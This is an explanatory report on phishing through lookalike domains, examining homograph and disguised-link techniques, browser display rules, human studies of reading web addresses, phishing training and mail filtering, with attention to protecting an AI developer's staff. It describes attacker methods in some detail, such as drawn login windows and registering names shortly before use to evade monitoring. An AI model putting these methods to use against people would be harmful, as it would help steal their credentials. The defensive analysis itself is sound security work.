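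Suzuki and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2019 with a longer list of targets, the 10,000 most popular .com sites. They built a database of similar-looking characters and compared names letter by letter, rather than comparing pictures of whole names. Among 955,512 IDNs under .com they found 3,280 homographs, of which 1,647 had a working web server. The largest blocklist they checked contained 242 of the 3,280 homographs, or 7 percent, close to the 100 in 1,516 that Liu and colleagues had found.

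Many of the others belonged to people hoping to sell the name or earn money from advertisements. But the homograph with the most traffic was an active phishing site that imitated Gmail. A sample of the world's domain name servers had recorded 615,447 lookups of it. The site sent visitors to different pages depending on their browser, a technique called cloaking, and it was still running in September 2019.

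The accented names that Le Pochat and colleagues studied looked safer. Of the 3,189 that were registered, at least half belonged to the owner of the original domain and a little over a third to somebody else, mostly speculators. None was on the main phishing blocklists, although one was running a survey scam. But Le Pochat and colleagues cite a study in which blocklists missed over 90 percent of phishing sites on squatted domains.

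### Plain-letter lookalikes are far more common

Counts of registered homographs are a poor guide to which domains phishers use. Interisle's yearly reports are the best source for that because they start from reported attacks. The 2025 edition covers nearly two million attacks between May 2024 and April 2025, which used 1,542,922 domains.

Only 2,655 of those domains, or 0.17 percent, were IDNs. About 52 times as many (137,860, or 8.9 percent) contained a well-known brand name spelt correctly, usually with something added. That ratio understates how much more common brand-name domains were than homographs, because Interisle did not count misspelt brand names and its IDN count included domains that were not homographs. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2022* (2022) classified 682 of that year's 1,907 IDNs as true homographs, more than half of which imitated cryptocurrency services.

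Phishers use few IDNs, and not simply because few exist. ICANN (2026) found that over the two years to September 2025, blocklists included 0.47 percent of all plain-letter names but only 0.09 percent of all IDNs. The rate varied widely by script. It was 0.04 percent for Chinese IDNs and 0.26 percent for Latin-script ones, which include accented imitations of Western brands. The Latin-script rate was a little over half the rate for plain-letter names.

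Names with added words are the largest group of lookalikes. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Kintis and colleagues (2017) searched nearly six years of domain name records for names that combined one of 268 American trademarks with other words or characters. They found 2.7 million, about a hundred times the number of misspellings of the same trademarks. Most of the abusive ones stayed in use for more than 1,000 days.

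*Study finds 28,000 fake domains mimic top websites* (Williams, 2026) reports a more recent count covering fewer brands, in which the web data company Decodo found 28,212 registered lookalikes of 20 heavily visited sites. For some brands, third parties had registered up to 13 percent of the variants that Decodo considered plausible.

Most phishing domains contain no exact brand name. Interisle notes that many people can't pick out the domain in a web address and some never look at it, so a phisher can use a nonsense name. TA419 did something similar with most of its domains.

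These numbers describe phishing of the general public. Interisle's 2022 report states that its data do not measure attacks on a few specific people, which are hard to detect and count. A lookalike address sent to as few people as SweetSpecter emailed might never appear in a public feed. A patient attacker with a short list of targets might use homographs more often than ordinary phishers do, but these studies lack the data to show whether that is so.

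### Names that imitate Claude and Anthropic

Several security companies count domains that imitate AI developers. Each company chooses what to include, and all benefit from high counts because they sell protection against such domains. BforeAI's *Anthropic Mythos Phishing Domains* (2026) reports 3,188 domains exploiting the Claude and Mythos names in the six weeks after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Many posed as security scanners or developer tools, so their likely victims were engineers.

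A month later, the company's *Fable, Claude, and Mythos Ban* (BforeAI, 2026) listed only 117 malicious domains, from the weeks around the US government's ban on Anthropic's most advanced models. Buyers registered 61 of them between 15 and 21 June, while the models were still offline. The two counts measure different things, so they can't show a trend, but the June dates suggest that buyers follow the news closely.

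*Claude phishing domains*, a public tracking page, listed 31 newly registered lookalikes in an ordinary week at the end of November 2026. It warns that they "may be used for phishing", and its screenshots show placeholder pages on domains not yet in use. The page gives customers' subscriptions, conversation histories and API keys as the likely targets. None of the three counts separates domains aimed at Anthropic's customers from those aimed at its staff.

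### What a developer can do itself

The simplest defence is to buy the lookalikes first, but few companies had done much of this when Liu and colleagues looked. Google held 19 of the 121 registered homographs of its main domain, and Facebook held none of the 98 registered for its own. Liu and colleagues generated 42,671 convincing homographs with a single changed character for 1,000 popular domains, or about 43 each. At an assumed ten dollars a year per name, buying all of these would cost only about $430 a year for an average domain, though names with two or more changed characters would add to that.

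A developer can't realistically register every lookalike that adds a word to its name. Suppose an attacker could put any of 1,000 plausible words before or after the name, with or without a hyphen, under any of 500 domain endings. Registering all two million resulting names would cost about $20 million a year. The developer's staff also log in to outside services for mail, code and chat, and a lookalike of one of those services could steal the same credentials. Only the service's owner can sensibly buy up those variants or file a trademark dispute over them.

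The alternative is to watch for new names. ICANN requires generic registries to provide lists of their domains, which companies can download daily and search for names close to their own. Most country-code registries keep their lists private.

Certificate logs fill part of this gap. A fake login page needs a certificate for its encrypted connection, or the browser will warn the visitor. Chrome and some other browsers accept only certificates recorded in public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency. Each entry contains the site's name, so a program can search new entries for lookalikes under any domain ending.

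BforeAI's larger count works out at about 76 domains a day, which would take an analyst more than twelve hours to sort at ten minutes each. The developer can block a dangerous-looking name on its own network and computers within minutes, without anyone's permission, but removing it from the internet depends on other organisations.

| Response | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Search of certificate logs | Minutes to a day after the site gets its certificate |
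| Search of registries' daily lists | Up to a day or more after the purchase |
| Complaint to the registrar | No fixed deadline |
| Fast trademark procedure | A few weeks |
| Ordinary trademark procedure | About two months |

An attacker who uses a name within an hour of buying it avoids nearly all of these defenses. The daily lists don't contain the name yet, and even if the certificate log does, an analyst has to notice it before the first employee clicks. With relay phishing, the attacker has a working session as soon as that employee logs in. A later takedown protects only employees who haven't opened the link.

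Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2023* (2023) found that 34 percent of phishing domains under generic endings went into use within 48 hours of first appearing, and that 46 percent were reported for phishing within 14 days.

A company can set its mail and web filters to block any domain that first appeared in the past two weeks, for example, without knowing what the name imitates. By Interisle's figures, this would block a little under half of the phishing domains under generic endings. A one-year rule would block about 85 percent, but it would also block every legitimate site less than a year old, so a company might instead show a warning for domains between two weeks and a year old.

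An attacker can get around an age rule by buying a name early and letting it age. That gives the developer months to find the name through monitoring, but only if it resembles something the developer is searching for. Monitoring would miss a generic name about shared documents. It would also miss free or cheap addresses under a hosting company's own domain, which registry rules don't cover and which Interisle found in 13 percent of phishing attacks in its 2025 data. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) reports that attackers themselves registered only about three quarters of phishing domains in recent years. The rest belonged to other people's websites that attackers had broken into, and many of those are old enough to pass any age rule.

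## How browsers decide which address to show

The browser determines whether the address bar shows a homograph domain in its original letters or in Punycode, and the name can fool a careful reader only in its original letters.

### Why browsers don't show Punycode everywhere

If browsers showed Punycode for every IDN, people who read only Latin letters would be safe from homographs with almost no inconvenience. But a person whose bank has a Russian or Arabic address would see a string of meaningless letters, and would find it harder to notice a fake because such strings look much alike.

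Chromium gives a similar reason for Chrome's middle course. Many of Chrome's billions of users don't read addresses in Latin letters, and showing Punycode or warnings on too many sites would make the web worse for them.

Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, held this view more strongly. In Mozilla's public discussion *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*, Gervase Markham, who shaped Firefox's policy, argued that if Russians had invented the internet and Latin letters had come later, owners of Latin names would have resented a browser that garbled their addresses because they looked like Cyrillic ones. Krebs on Security (2018), a security news site, asked why Firefox alone among the major browsers did not flag lookalike IDNs, and concluded that Mozilla did not want to seem to treat "the non-Western world as second-class citizens".

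One compromise is to show only the alphabets that the user reads. Chrome did this until version 51, using the browser's language settings, and Internet Explorer used the languages installed in Windows. Markham objected that people share computers and that many Russian speakers use an English version of Windows. The owner of a Russian address could not know which customers would see it properly.

Jungshik Shin, who worked on Chrome's rules, pointed out that language settings protect only people who don't read the alphabet in question. For a Russian reader, the browser shows Cyrillic names in their original letters, and that reader can't tell a Cyrillic a from a Latin one either.

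Chrome and Firefox now apply the same rules to all users, whatever their language, and look for suspicious features in the name itself. This harms honest owners much less than showing Punycode everywhere. When Chrome's engineers proposed their rules, they estimated in a bug report to Mozilla that the rules would affect about 2,000 of the million or so IDNs under .com. A later rule added about 2,800. The total is roughly 0.5 percent, though nobody in the discussion knew how many of the affected names belonged to honest owners.

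### Chrome's rules

Chrome checks each label (the parts of the name separated by dots) separately and shows any label that fails a check in Punycode. It also does this for labels in front of the registrable domain, which registries don't control.

**Permitted characters.** Chrome first decodes the label from Punycode. It leaves the label in Punycode if decoding fails, for example because the label breaks the rules on combining left-to-right and right-to-left text. Each character must then belong to the set that the Unicode Consortium considers suitable for names. Chrome also has its own list of banned characters. Well over 90 percent of the .com names that the proposed rules would have affected failed because they contained characters outside the permitted set.

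If a label mixes Latin, Cyrillic or Greek letters with one another, as a Latin name with a single Cyrillic letter does, the browser shows it in Punycode. Basic Latin letters can appear beside Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, because names in those languages often include them, but not beside any other script. Browsers also check for digits from two numbering systems, invisible characters, and characters outside their normal setting, such as Catalan's raised dot anywhere other than between two l's.

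A label written in one foreign alphabet passes the rule against mixing alphabets, even if each of its letters resembles a Latin one. Chrome shows such a label in Punycode unless the domain's ending suits the alphabet. For example, it shows a Cyrillic label made entirely of lookalikes in Punycode under .com, but in Cyrillic under endings that are written in Cyrillic or host many Cyrillic names, such as .ru. This exception keeps ordinary Russian words that use only those letters readable.

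**Comparison with well-known sites.** The last check catches accented Latin letters, which no rule about alphabets can forbid. Chrome removes accents and other marks from the registrable domain, then replaces each remaining character with a standard representative of its shape, so that a Cyrillic a becomes a Latin a. Unicode's security standard calls the result a skeleton. Two names $x$ and $y$ count as lookalikes if

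$$\mathrm{skeleton}(x) = \mathrm{skeleton}(y)$$

The skeleton of `éxample.com` is `example.com`. If `example.com` were on Chrome's list of top domains, Chrome would show the accented name in Punycode. Otherwise, it would show the accent. This last check is fast because Chrome can compute the skeletons of the listed sites in advance and then look up one skeleton per visit, but it protects only the sites on the list.

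Punycode is a weak signal even when the rules work, because the address bar shows an odd string with no explanation. In 2017, a Mozilla engineer doubted that it was useful to ordinary users at all. The rules help mainly because a lookalike name shown in Punycode no longer resembles the name it imitates.

### Zheng's imitation of apple.com

Xudong Zheng's demonstration shows why browsers check for whole-alphabet lookalikes. On 14 April 2017, he published a page on a domain he had bought, which Chrome, Firefox and Opera displayed as `apple.com` (Zheng, 2017, *Phishing with Unicode Domains*). In the fonts that Chrome and Firefox used, it looked identical to Apple's real address.

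Every letter before the dot in Zheng's domain name was Cyrillic. All were permitted characters, so the name passed the first group of checks. It also passed the mixing rule because it used only one alphabet. If Zheng had replaced only the first letter with a Cyrillic one, the browsers would have shown Punycode.

Zheng had reported the problem to Chrome and Firefox on 20 January 2017. Chrome's developers had added a fix to the code by 24 March, and it was reaching users in Chrome 58 when he published. According to a Mozilla engineer, the new rule checked whether all the Cyrillic letters in a label belonged to a set of 22 that resemble Latin letters. If they did, and the domain's ending was in Latin letters, Chrome showed Punycode. Zheng's domain meets both conditions, so Chrome now shows it as a string starting with `xn--`.

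Firefox's engineers had considered banning one of the letters used in the spoof, but two reviewers rejected the idea because legitimate Cyrillic names might need it. Markham argued that the .com registry should not have sold the name, and said he had never seen anyone lose anything of value to such a spoof. He also argued that an important site usually has no whole-Cyrillic imitation, and never more than one, because most names contain a letter with no Cyrillic lookalike.

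His argument holds up well for mass phishing, which rarely uses IDNs, but it is less reassuring for a company whose name has such a lookalike.

### Chrome's full-page warning

The display rules do nothing about plain-letter lookalikes. Google added a separate feature in Chrome 75 that covers some of them. The Chromium Blog's announcement gave the example of a Google address with a zero in place of a letter. When it detects a lookalike, Chrome stops the page from loading, shows a full-page warning and usually asks whether the user meant a different site.

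In its basic form, the warning appears if the new site has the same skeleton as one of the 500 most popular domains or a site the user has recently engaged with. Chrome measures engagement with a score for each site. The check runs entirely on the user's computer, so Google doesn't learn which sites it compared. Chrome skips the warning in these cases:

- The user already has at least a medium engagement score with the new site.
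- The new site is itself on Chrome's list of popular domains.
- The user has clicked "Ignore" for that site in the same tab.
- The address redirects straight to the real site, as a company's own spare domains often do.

Chromium's *"Lookalike" Warnings in Google Chrome* describes a wider set of patterns. Chrome also looks for names that differ from a known one by a few characters, and for names that put another site's whole address in front of their own domain. If Chrome is less certain, it shows only a small pop-up. The user can always continue to the site. The engineers write that they can't catch all lookalikes and often flag harmless ones, but they want to force attackers to use less convincing names.

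The July 2025 attack on npm package maintainers used a domain with one changed letter, which is the kind of change these checks look for. At least one maintainer still gave up his credentials.

### Firefox, Safari and Edge

Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm* explains that until 2012 Firefox showed original letters only under endings whose registries had applied to Mozilla and proved that they had rules against spoofing. That became unworkable when ICANN prepared to open many new endings. In 2012 Firefox began applying its own rules on mixing alphabets, but it kept the list of trusted endings and skipped the new checks for addresses under them.

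About a decade ago, someone reported to Mozilla that Firefox normally displayed .org names that mixed Latin and Cyrillic letters. Firefox's engineers replied that this was by design, because .org was on the browser's trusted list. Mozilla has since fixed this behavior.

From Firefox 110 onwards, Mozilla's engineers worked through the test cases that Chromium's developers had written for their own rules. They disabled the tests that Firefox still failed, and Mozilla's *Fix even more IDN spoofing cases* records the plan to address those too. In August 2024, more than seven years after Zheng's report, a tester found that Firefox still displayed his domain as `apple.com`. In the discussion in Mozilla's *network.IDN_show_punycode stopped working*, one engineer wrote that any general solution would also affect legitimate Cyrillic names under .com, while another promised a fix.

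By version 147, Firefox had added a check like Chrome's, according to the Debian operating system project's copy of the source file *nsIDNService.cpp*. If a label has Cyrillic letters and all of them resemble Latin ones, Firefox shows the label in Punycode, unless the address has a Cyrillic ending or one of eight others, including .ru and .bg. A similar check covers Thai. Firefox also shows certain letters only under the endings of places that use them, such as two Icelandic letters under the endings of Iceland and the Faroe Islands.

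The Firefox function that decides how to display an address receives only the label and the domain's ending, so it can't compare the name with those of popular sites. An accented imitation of a well-known address may therefore appear with its accent in Firefox even if Chrome shows it in Punycode.

Firefox highlights part of the address to help the user see which site they are on. According to Mozilla, it highlighted IDN addresses incorrectly until version 151, released in 2026.

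Apple chose a blunter method much earlier. In March 2005, Gruber (2005) reported that a Safari update no longer showed scripts resembling Latin by default, but still showed others, such as Asian scripts. Debian's *URLHelpers.cpp*, a file from Safari's engine, WebKit, still refers to a list of allowed scripts. A separate function in older WebKit code treats certain lookalike characters as unsafe.

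Zheng found that Safari was not vulnerable to his demonstration. However, because Safari excludes some scripts, its users see legitimate names in those scripts displayed as Punycode more often than Chrome's users do.

Microsoft rebuilt Edge on Chromium's code in 2020, so Edge now follows Chrome's display rules, as Punycoder, a website about the encoding, notes. Microsoft has added Website Typo Protection, which warns about misspelt versions of other sites' addresses, so Edge, too, offers some protection against plain-letter lookalikes.

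### What a large browser test found

Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*, tested how well such rules worked in practice in five desktop browsers (Chrome, Firefox, Safari, Edge and Internet Explorer) and two mobile ones (Chrome on Android and Safari on iOS), using versions released between January 2015 and April 2020. They treated each browser as a black box, using an automated tool to open more than 9,000 test names and record whether the browser displayed the original letters or Punycode.

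All seven browsers had weaknesses that let some homographs through. In a separate user study, the names that got through still deceived people.

The rules did not always get stricter, and Chrome allowed some homographs again after blocking them. The abstract doesn't give Chrome's reasons, but the .ru exception shows how a rule can be loosened. When Chrome's developers first wrote the rule against whole-Cyrillic lookalikes, a Mozilla engineer understood that it would apply under .ru. The current policy exempts .ru, presumably because Chrome was showing too many legitimate Russian names as unreadable Punycode.

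These results show that gaps existed, but not how often an attacker would succeed. The researchers designed the names to probe the rules, so even a high pass rate would not mean that a similar share of real homographs gets through. An attacker needs only one name that works, though, and can test candidates in a browser before buying any.

Since April 2020, Microsoft has retired Internet Explorer, and Edge now uses Chrome's rules. Firefox has added the checks described above. Safari has become stricter in at least one way. Christensen (2022), in *Punycode Arabic diacritics when not preceded by an Arabic code point*, records a change that makes WebKit show Punycode when an Arabic mark follows a character from another script. The study's specific findings are therefore out of date. But each of these changes closed a gap that engineers had learned about, often from an outside report, and new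 characters and fonts keep arriving, so a company should not assume that no gaps remain.

### What a company can change

A company that manages its employees' browsers can change a few relevant settings, most of which reduce protection. One Chrome policy suppresses lookalike warnings on domains the company lists, since a company's own domains sometimes resemble one another and trigger false alarms. The Center for Internet Security, which publishes widely used configuration checklists, recommends leaving the policy disabled, according to G5 Cyber Security's *Ensure 'Suppress lookalike domain warnings on domains' is set to 'Disabled'*. Exempting one known domain does little harm, but a long list that nobody reviews could be harmful.

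Edge has a similar list of exceptions for its typo protection. Microsoft notes that the list has no effect if the company uses Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, its security product for company computers. Administrators then have to manage allowed and blocked sites in Defender. An administrator who doesn't know this could fill in the browser setting and wrongly believe it works.

Of these settings, only Firefox's adds protection against homographs, by showing all IDNs in Punycode. In 2024 it stopped working in test versions of Firefox 130, apparently because Mozilla had removed it on purpose, and Mozilla restored it after a user complained. A Mozilla engineer called it unsuitable as a general solution because very few people know about it and it suits only those who don't need other alphabets.

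A company can also block all IDNs. Every encoded label starts with `xn--`, so a filter can match that prefix without a list of lookalikes. Chipp.in, a technology news site, describes a one-line rule that does this in the browser extension uBlock Origin. The extension's creator wrote the rule, which lets users proceed to a blocked address or add exceptions. Staff who read Chinese or Russian websites would often need exceptions. The rule causes little inconvenience for a team that works entirely in English, but it doesn't block lookalikes spelled with plain letters.

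None of these settings lets a company add its own login pages to the list of sites that Chrome compares new addresses with.

### Does the protection reach an AI developer's logins?

Chrome's protection varies widely across the sites where an AI developer's employees log in. Some are among the most popular on the internet, such as the large mail and code-hosting services. Others include the company's own login page, which hardly anyone outside it visits, and the sites of small suppliers like the analytics firm Mixpanel.

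Browsers apply the rules on permitted characters, mixed alphabets and whole-alphabet lookalikes to every name, so they show a homograph of an obscure login page in Punycode just as they would a homograph of Google's. Only the comparison with known sites depends on which site the attacker imitates.

| Site that the attacker imitates | Imitation with letters from another alphabet | Imitation with an accented Latin letter | Imitation with one plain letter changed |
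|---|---|---|---|
| Very popular service | Punycode under most endings | Punycode | Warning likely |
| Company login page that the employee uses often | Punycode under most endings | Accent visible, but full-page warning | Warning likely |
| Small supplier that the employee rarely visits | Punycode under most endings | Accent visible, no warning | No warning |

The middle row depends on the individual computer. Chrome compares new addresses only with sites that the user has engaged with, so two colleagues who click the same link can get different results. Employees in their first week and people with replacement laptops have little history, and both might expect unfamiliar login requests. A login page may also get a low engagement score, because people spend only a few seconds on it before going on to the application they wanted.

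A developer can get better protection from browsers by sending all logins through one domain, preferably one that employees also use for other work. Each employee's browser is then more likely to treat that domain as familiar. The public domains of the largest developers are probably also among the top sites that Chrome protects for all users.

Google and Mozilla also use Safe Browsing, a service that warns users about sites already known to be dangerous. Mozilla cited it in 2017 as a reason for not adding a rule against Zheng's trick. Shin wanted the Safe Browsing team to do more about homographs, but acknowledged that the service can't react fast enough if someone registers a domain and uses it against a specific person within a few hours. A targeted attack on an AI developer would probably follow this pattern.

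Users can also ignore an address bar that is correct. In the July 2026 campaign against AI policy experts, the attackers drew an imitation Chrome login window inside their page. Chrome's rules govern only the real address bar, and its warning applies only when the whole page goes to a lookalike site, so anything an attacker draws inside the page can show any address, in any letters.

Zheng and Chromium's engineers recommend password managers, which fill in each password only on the domain where the user saved it. A manager compares the characters in the domain name rather than their shapes, so it protects the login page of a tiny supplier as well as Google's. The user can still copy the password and paste it into a lookalike site by hand.

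### Email, chat and documents

Most employees first see a link in an email, a chat message or a shared document. The programs that display these have their own rules for showing addresses, and many are less strict than browsers. Le Pochat and colleagues found that applications handled IDNs inconsistently and discovered a flaw in Apple's Mail app for iOS that phishers could have used.

Mail providers offer some protection before a link reaches the browser. Shortly after Zheng's demonstration, the security researcher Richard Clayton wrote in *Phishing with Unicode Domains* (2017) that attackers might have difficulty getting names with mixed alphabets delivered to users of the large email providers, citing 2016 guidance from an industry group against email abuse. Such filtering helps with corporate mail, but links in chat tools and documents don't necessarily pass through the same filter.

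Copying an address from the address bar can reveal a homograph. According to Chipp.in, Chrome and other Chromium-based browsers put the Punycode version on the clipboard, so an employee who pastes a suspicious address into a message to the security team will send the `xn--` form. This works only after the page is open. A link copied from an email may keep its original letters and look just as convincing to the colleague who receives it.

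## Disguised links, and how people and scanners judge them

A disguised link can lead to a domain made entirely of ordinary letters, so browser rules about foreign alphabets don't affect it. Such a link works because people misread the address or never see it.

### Disguises that need no foreign letters

The simplest disguise puts a trusted name in a part of the address that doesn't identify the site, such as in front of the real domain, in the path or before an @ sign. A long string of extra characters can also push the real domain off the edge of a phone screen.

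A link shortener replaces a long address with a short one on its own domain and forwards visitors to the original, so the reader sees only the shortener's name. Ordinary websites can forward visitors too, and an attacker can chain several of these redirects so that the real domain appears only when the last page loads. TA419 used a shortened link in this way against AI policy experts.

Another disguise mixes left-to-right text, such as English, with right-to-left text, such as Arabic or Hebrew, in one address. Browsers use the Unicode bidirectional algorithm to arrange the pieces on the screen. *BIDI Swap* (2025), published by the data security company Varonis, reports that the algorithm usually displays the domain correctly but is less reliable with the parts around it. Text from elsewhere in the address can then appear where a reader expects the site's name.

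Varonis looked at how four browsers handled the problem:

- **Chrome.** Its developers have known about the problem for more than ten years. Its lookalike warning caught only some well-known domains in Varonis's tests.
- **Firefox.** Its developers have also known for a long time. Varonis thought that Firefox's highlighting of the domain in the address bar made such fakes easier to spot.
- **Edge.** Microsoft marked Varonis's report as resolved, but Edge still seemed to display the addresses in the same way.
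- **Arc.** Varonis thought this browser handled the addresses correctly, but its makers no longer develop it.

Varonis advises people to hover over links and check the site's certificate. Neither check is strong, because fake sites have certificates too and a page can imitate the preview that appears when hovering over a link.

A page can also imitate a whole browser window, as TA419's did. The Hacker News' *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (2026) describes a campaign that researchers at Island, a maker of browsers for companies, disclosed in October. The attackers built websites for invented advertising products that carried the names of well-known AI systems. Each site had a "Connect" button that opened what looked like a separate login window, with an address bar showing a genuine Google address or the address of a company's login page at Okta,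 which many employers use for single sign-on. The window was drawn inside the page, and the browser's real address bar still showed the phishing domain.

Human operators watched the logins live. They could reject a password and ask for another, or choose which verification step the victim saw next. One of the sites appeared on 16 September, a little over a week after Meta launched the AI agent whose name it used.

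The victims were people who manage advertising accounts, but the same kind of drawing could imitate an AI developer's own login page. A user can expose the fake by trying to drag the window past the edge of the page, because a drawn window can't leave it. Few people would think to try this during a routine login.

### How well people read addresses

In *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested how well people read web addresses with no email or page to distract them. They showed 94 American adults, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, up to 19 addresses each and asked which site each one led to. An answer counted as correct if it named the real site or called the address untrustworthy.

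The participants got 93 percent of the real addresses right but only 40 percent of the disguised ones.

| Disguise | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Misspelt name | 70% |
| Homograph | 53% |
| Trusted name in the path | 40% |
| Trusted name with "secure" added | 36% |
| Trusted name before an @ sign | 32% |
| Trusted name in front of the real domain | 31% |
| Very long string in front of the real domain | 26% |

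Each disguise received about 85 answers on average, so gaps of a few points mean little. The gap between the second and third rows and the rest is more reliable. People were better at noticing altered letters than a correctly spelt name in the wrong place. Putting a trusted name in front of any cheap domain would therefore have fooled more of these readers than buying a homograph.

About 73 percent of participants mainly looked for the name of a familiar organisation, and 11 percent for a description of what the site does. Only 16 percent consistently looked for the domain, and they did best, with a median score of 62.5 percent. Even so, 96 percent of all participants believed their own methods protected them well enough. More than a quarter said they judged a link by whether it had `https`, which does not show who owns the site.

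People at work would probably do worse, because they read addresses while trying to do something else. Reynolds and colleagues always showed the real addresses first, which may have affected the answers about the disguised ones.

The homographs in that test looked similar but not identical to the real names. Thao, Sawaya and colleagues (2019), in *Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition*, measured how well people judge domains as the difference shrinks. They showed 2,067 internet users in Japan 11 imitation domains and seven genuine ones, and asked whether each was safe and why. Calling an imitation unsafe counted as correct only if the person gave a valid reason.

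On average, 16.6 percent of participants recognised an imitation with a visible difference, such as an accent or a missing letter. Four people, or 0.19 percent, recognised one that looked nearly identical to the real name, and nobody recognised the three that looked identical. Hu and colleagues similarly found that homographs which get past browsers' rules still deceive people.

Participants did even worse with genuine domains they did not know well, accepting them only 14 percent of the time on average. About 68 percent accepted a perfect imitation of Amazon's main address, while only 13 percent accepted `amazonaws.com`, the real domain of Amazon's cloud service. They seem to have judged names by how familiar they looked, and a perfect homograph looks the same as the name it imitates.

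### Highlighting the domain

Browsers show the domain in darker text than the rest of the address to help people spot fake sites. *Does Domain Highlighting Help People Identify Phishing Sites?* (Lin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 22 people at the University of Calgary. Each person judged 16 web pages, half of them fake. The fakes were exact copies of the real pages, so the address was the only clue.

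The participants rated only 25 percent of the fakes as unsafe and 57 percent as safe. When the researchers asked them to judge the pages again while looking at the address bar, they rated 34 percent as unsafe and still rated 44 percent as safe.

Nine of the 22 participants judged pages only by their content and ignored the address. Some who noticed a problem dismissed it. One participant found the highlighted part of a bank's address strange but decided that "banks are secure". Another noticed a digit in place of a letter but trusted the page because the site was familiar.

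Lin and colleagues tested the highlighting and the instruction to look at the address bar together, so their results can't show which one helped. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Ineffectiveness of Domain Highlighting as a Tool to Help Users Identify Phishing Webpage*, repeated the test online with 320 people and six pages. According to the summary in the research archive CPS-VO, highlighting made little difference even when people looked at the address bar as instructed. Xiong, Proctor and colleagues (2017), in *Is Domain Highlighting Actually Helpful in Identifying Phishing Web Pages?*, again found that people missed many fakes with highlighted domains. They concluded that people either didn't know the warning signs or didn't know how to use them.

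Reynolds and colleagues tried a fuller set of display aids, including highlighting, Punycode for names with mixed alphabets, and removal of any text before an @ sign. People with these aids identified 61 percent of all addresses, compared with 56 percent for people without them, a statistically significant but small difference.

A more radical design would show only the site's name. Google tested something like this in Chrome in 2014 and dropped it after a vocal group of expert users complained.

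### Do engineers read addresses better?

An AI developer's staff know far more about computers than the average participant in these studies, so the general results might not apply to them. The evidence on technical knowledge is limited, but it doesn't suggest that such knowledge makes people much better at judging links.

Twelve of Lin and colleagues' 22 participants were graduate students in engineering or computer science, but none had training in security. Seven of the 22 consistently checked the address bar. One of these caught every fake, but four missed at least half. Reynolds and colleagues gave their participants a standard questionnaire about security habits and found no significant association between their scores and how well they read addresses.

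In the Japanese survey, people with more security knowledge were better at recognising the visibly altered homographs, but they were also more likely to reject genuine domains. This suggests that knowledge made them more suspicious in general. Someone who calls nearly everything fake will catch most fakes, but an engineer who did this at work would reject many real login pages and probably soon stop checking.

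Studying or working in computing made no significant difference to how well people recognised the altered names. It did help with one genuine name, `amazonaws.com`, which people in computing are more likely to have seen before. After Thao and colleagues explained homographs and asked the questions again, working in computing significantly predicted good answers. However, the result had only moved from just short of the usual significance threshold to just past it, which is weak evidence that engineers learn faster.

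None of these studies tested experienced software engineers on the services they use every day. Engineers may do better there because they know the real domains. But the npm maintainers who logged in on lookalike pages in 2025 also knew the service well, and knowing the real domain doesn't help when the fake one looks identical on the screen.

### What training achieves

Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest careful test of this practice with a comparison group for each email. The study covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, who received ten different test emails over eight months in 2023.

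The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Employees in four groups saw a training page after clicking a link. The page either presented plain text or asked questions, and it either gave general advice or explained the warning signs in the email just received. The fifth group, a control, saw only an error page.

The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered much more. Only 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 30.8 percent clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. About 9 percent clicked on the messages about shared documents, the theme TA419 used. Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once, including hundreds who clicked for the first time on the eighth email.

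The hospital also requires every employee to take a yearly security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked.

More than half of the visits to the training pages lasted under ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24 percent of cases. Those who completed an interactive session were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email than people who received interactive training without completing it. They may have been more careful to begin with, but people who completed the plain-text training showed no such improvement, and each additional plain-text session completed was associated with an 18.5 percent higher chance of clicking.

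Ho and colleagues describe similar results from earlier trials in real workplaces. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received training clicked more often than those who did not. Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference over three rounds of test emails. In a later trial, Lain and colleagues found a small improvement, but emails that only warned of consequences worked just as well. Training has appeared much more effective in laboratory studies, where volunteers sometimes spent 15 minutes on it.

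Such training would have a small effect for an AI developer. Suppose an attacker writes to ten employees and each has a 10 percent chance of clicking, the median in the hospital's tests. The chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If training reduced each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points, this would fall to about 58 percent. Even if all ten had completed interactive training and it had caused the full 19 percent reduction, the chance would be about 57 percent.

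Not every click would lead to a stolen login, since some people would stop at the login page. Hospital staff may also respond to training differently from researchers, who might find the subject more interesting. But the training taught people to recognise suspicious emails in general, which is arguably easier than finding the real domain in a disguised address.

Training people to report suspicious messages can still be useful. Ho and colleagues did not measure this, but they cite evidence from Lain and colleagues that some employees report mass phishing quickly. One report lets a security team block the domain and check who else received the link. If an attacker writes to only ten people, the company is less likely to get that report.

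### How mail filters and link scanners judge a link

Software checks most corporate email before anyone reads it. A mail filter examines who sent the message and how much it resembles known phishing. It also compares the links' destinations with blocklists and may open them in an automated browser to check whether each page looks like a copy of a known login page or asks for a password on an unfamiliar domain. Some systems check the link again when the user clicks.

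Ho and colleagues' trial shows by accident how well mail filtering can work. The hospital had to exempt the test emails from Microsoft's mail filter, and when it set up the exemption incorrectly for two groups, the filter quarantined nearly all of their test emails. The system's crawler also opened some of the links, so the researchers had to exclude its visits from the click counts. The click rates in such trials therefore describe people without their filter's protection.

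Filters still miss some messages, and at a large organisation a small miss rate can let thousands through. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), the same hospital system receives about 30 million emails a month, and its filter blocks half of them. The magazine calculates that even a 99.9 percent success rate could let through roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails.

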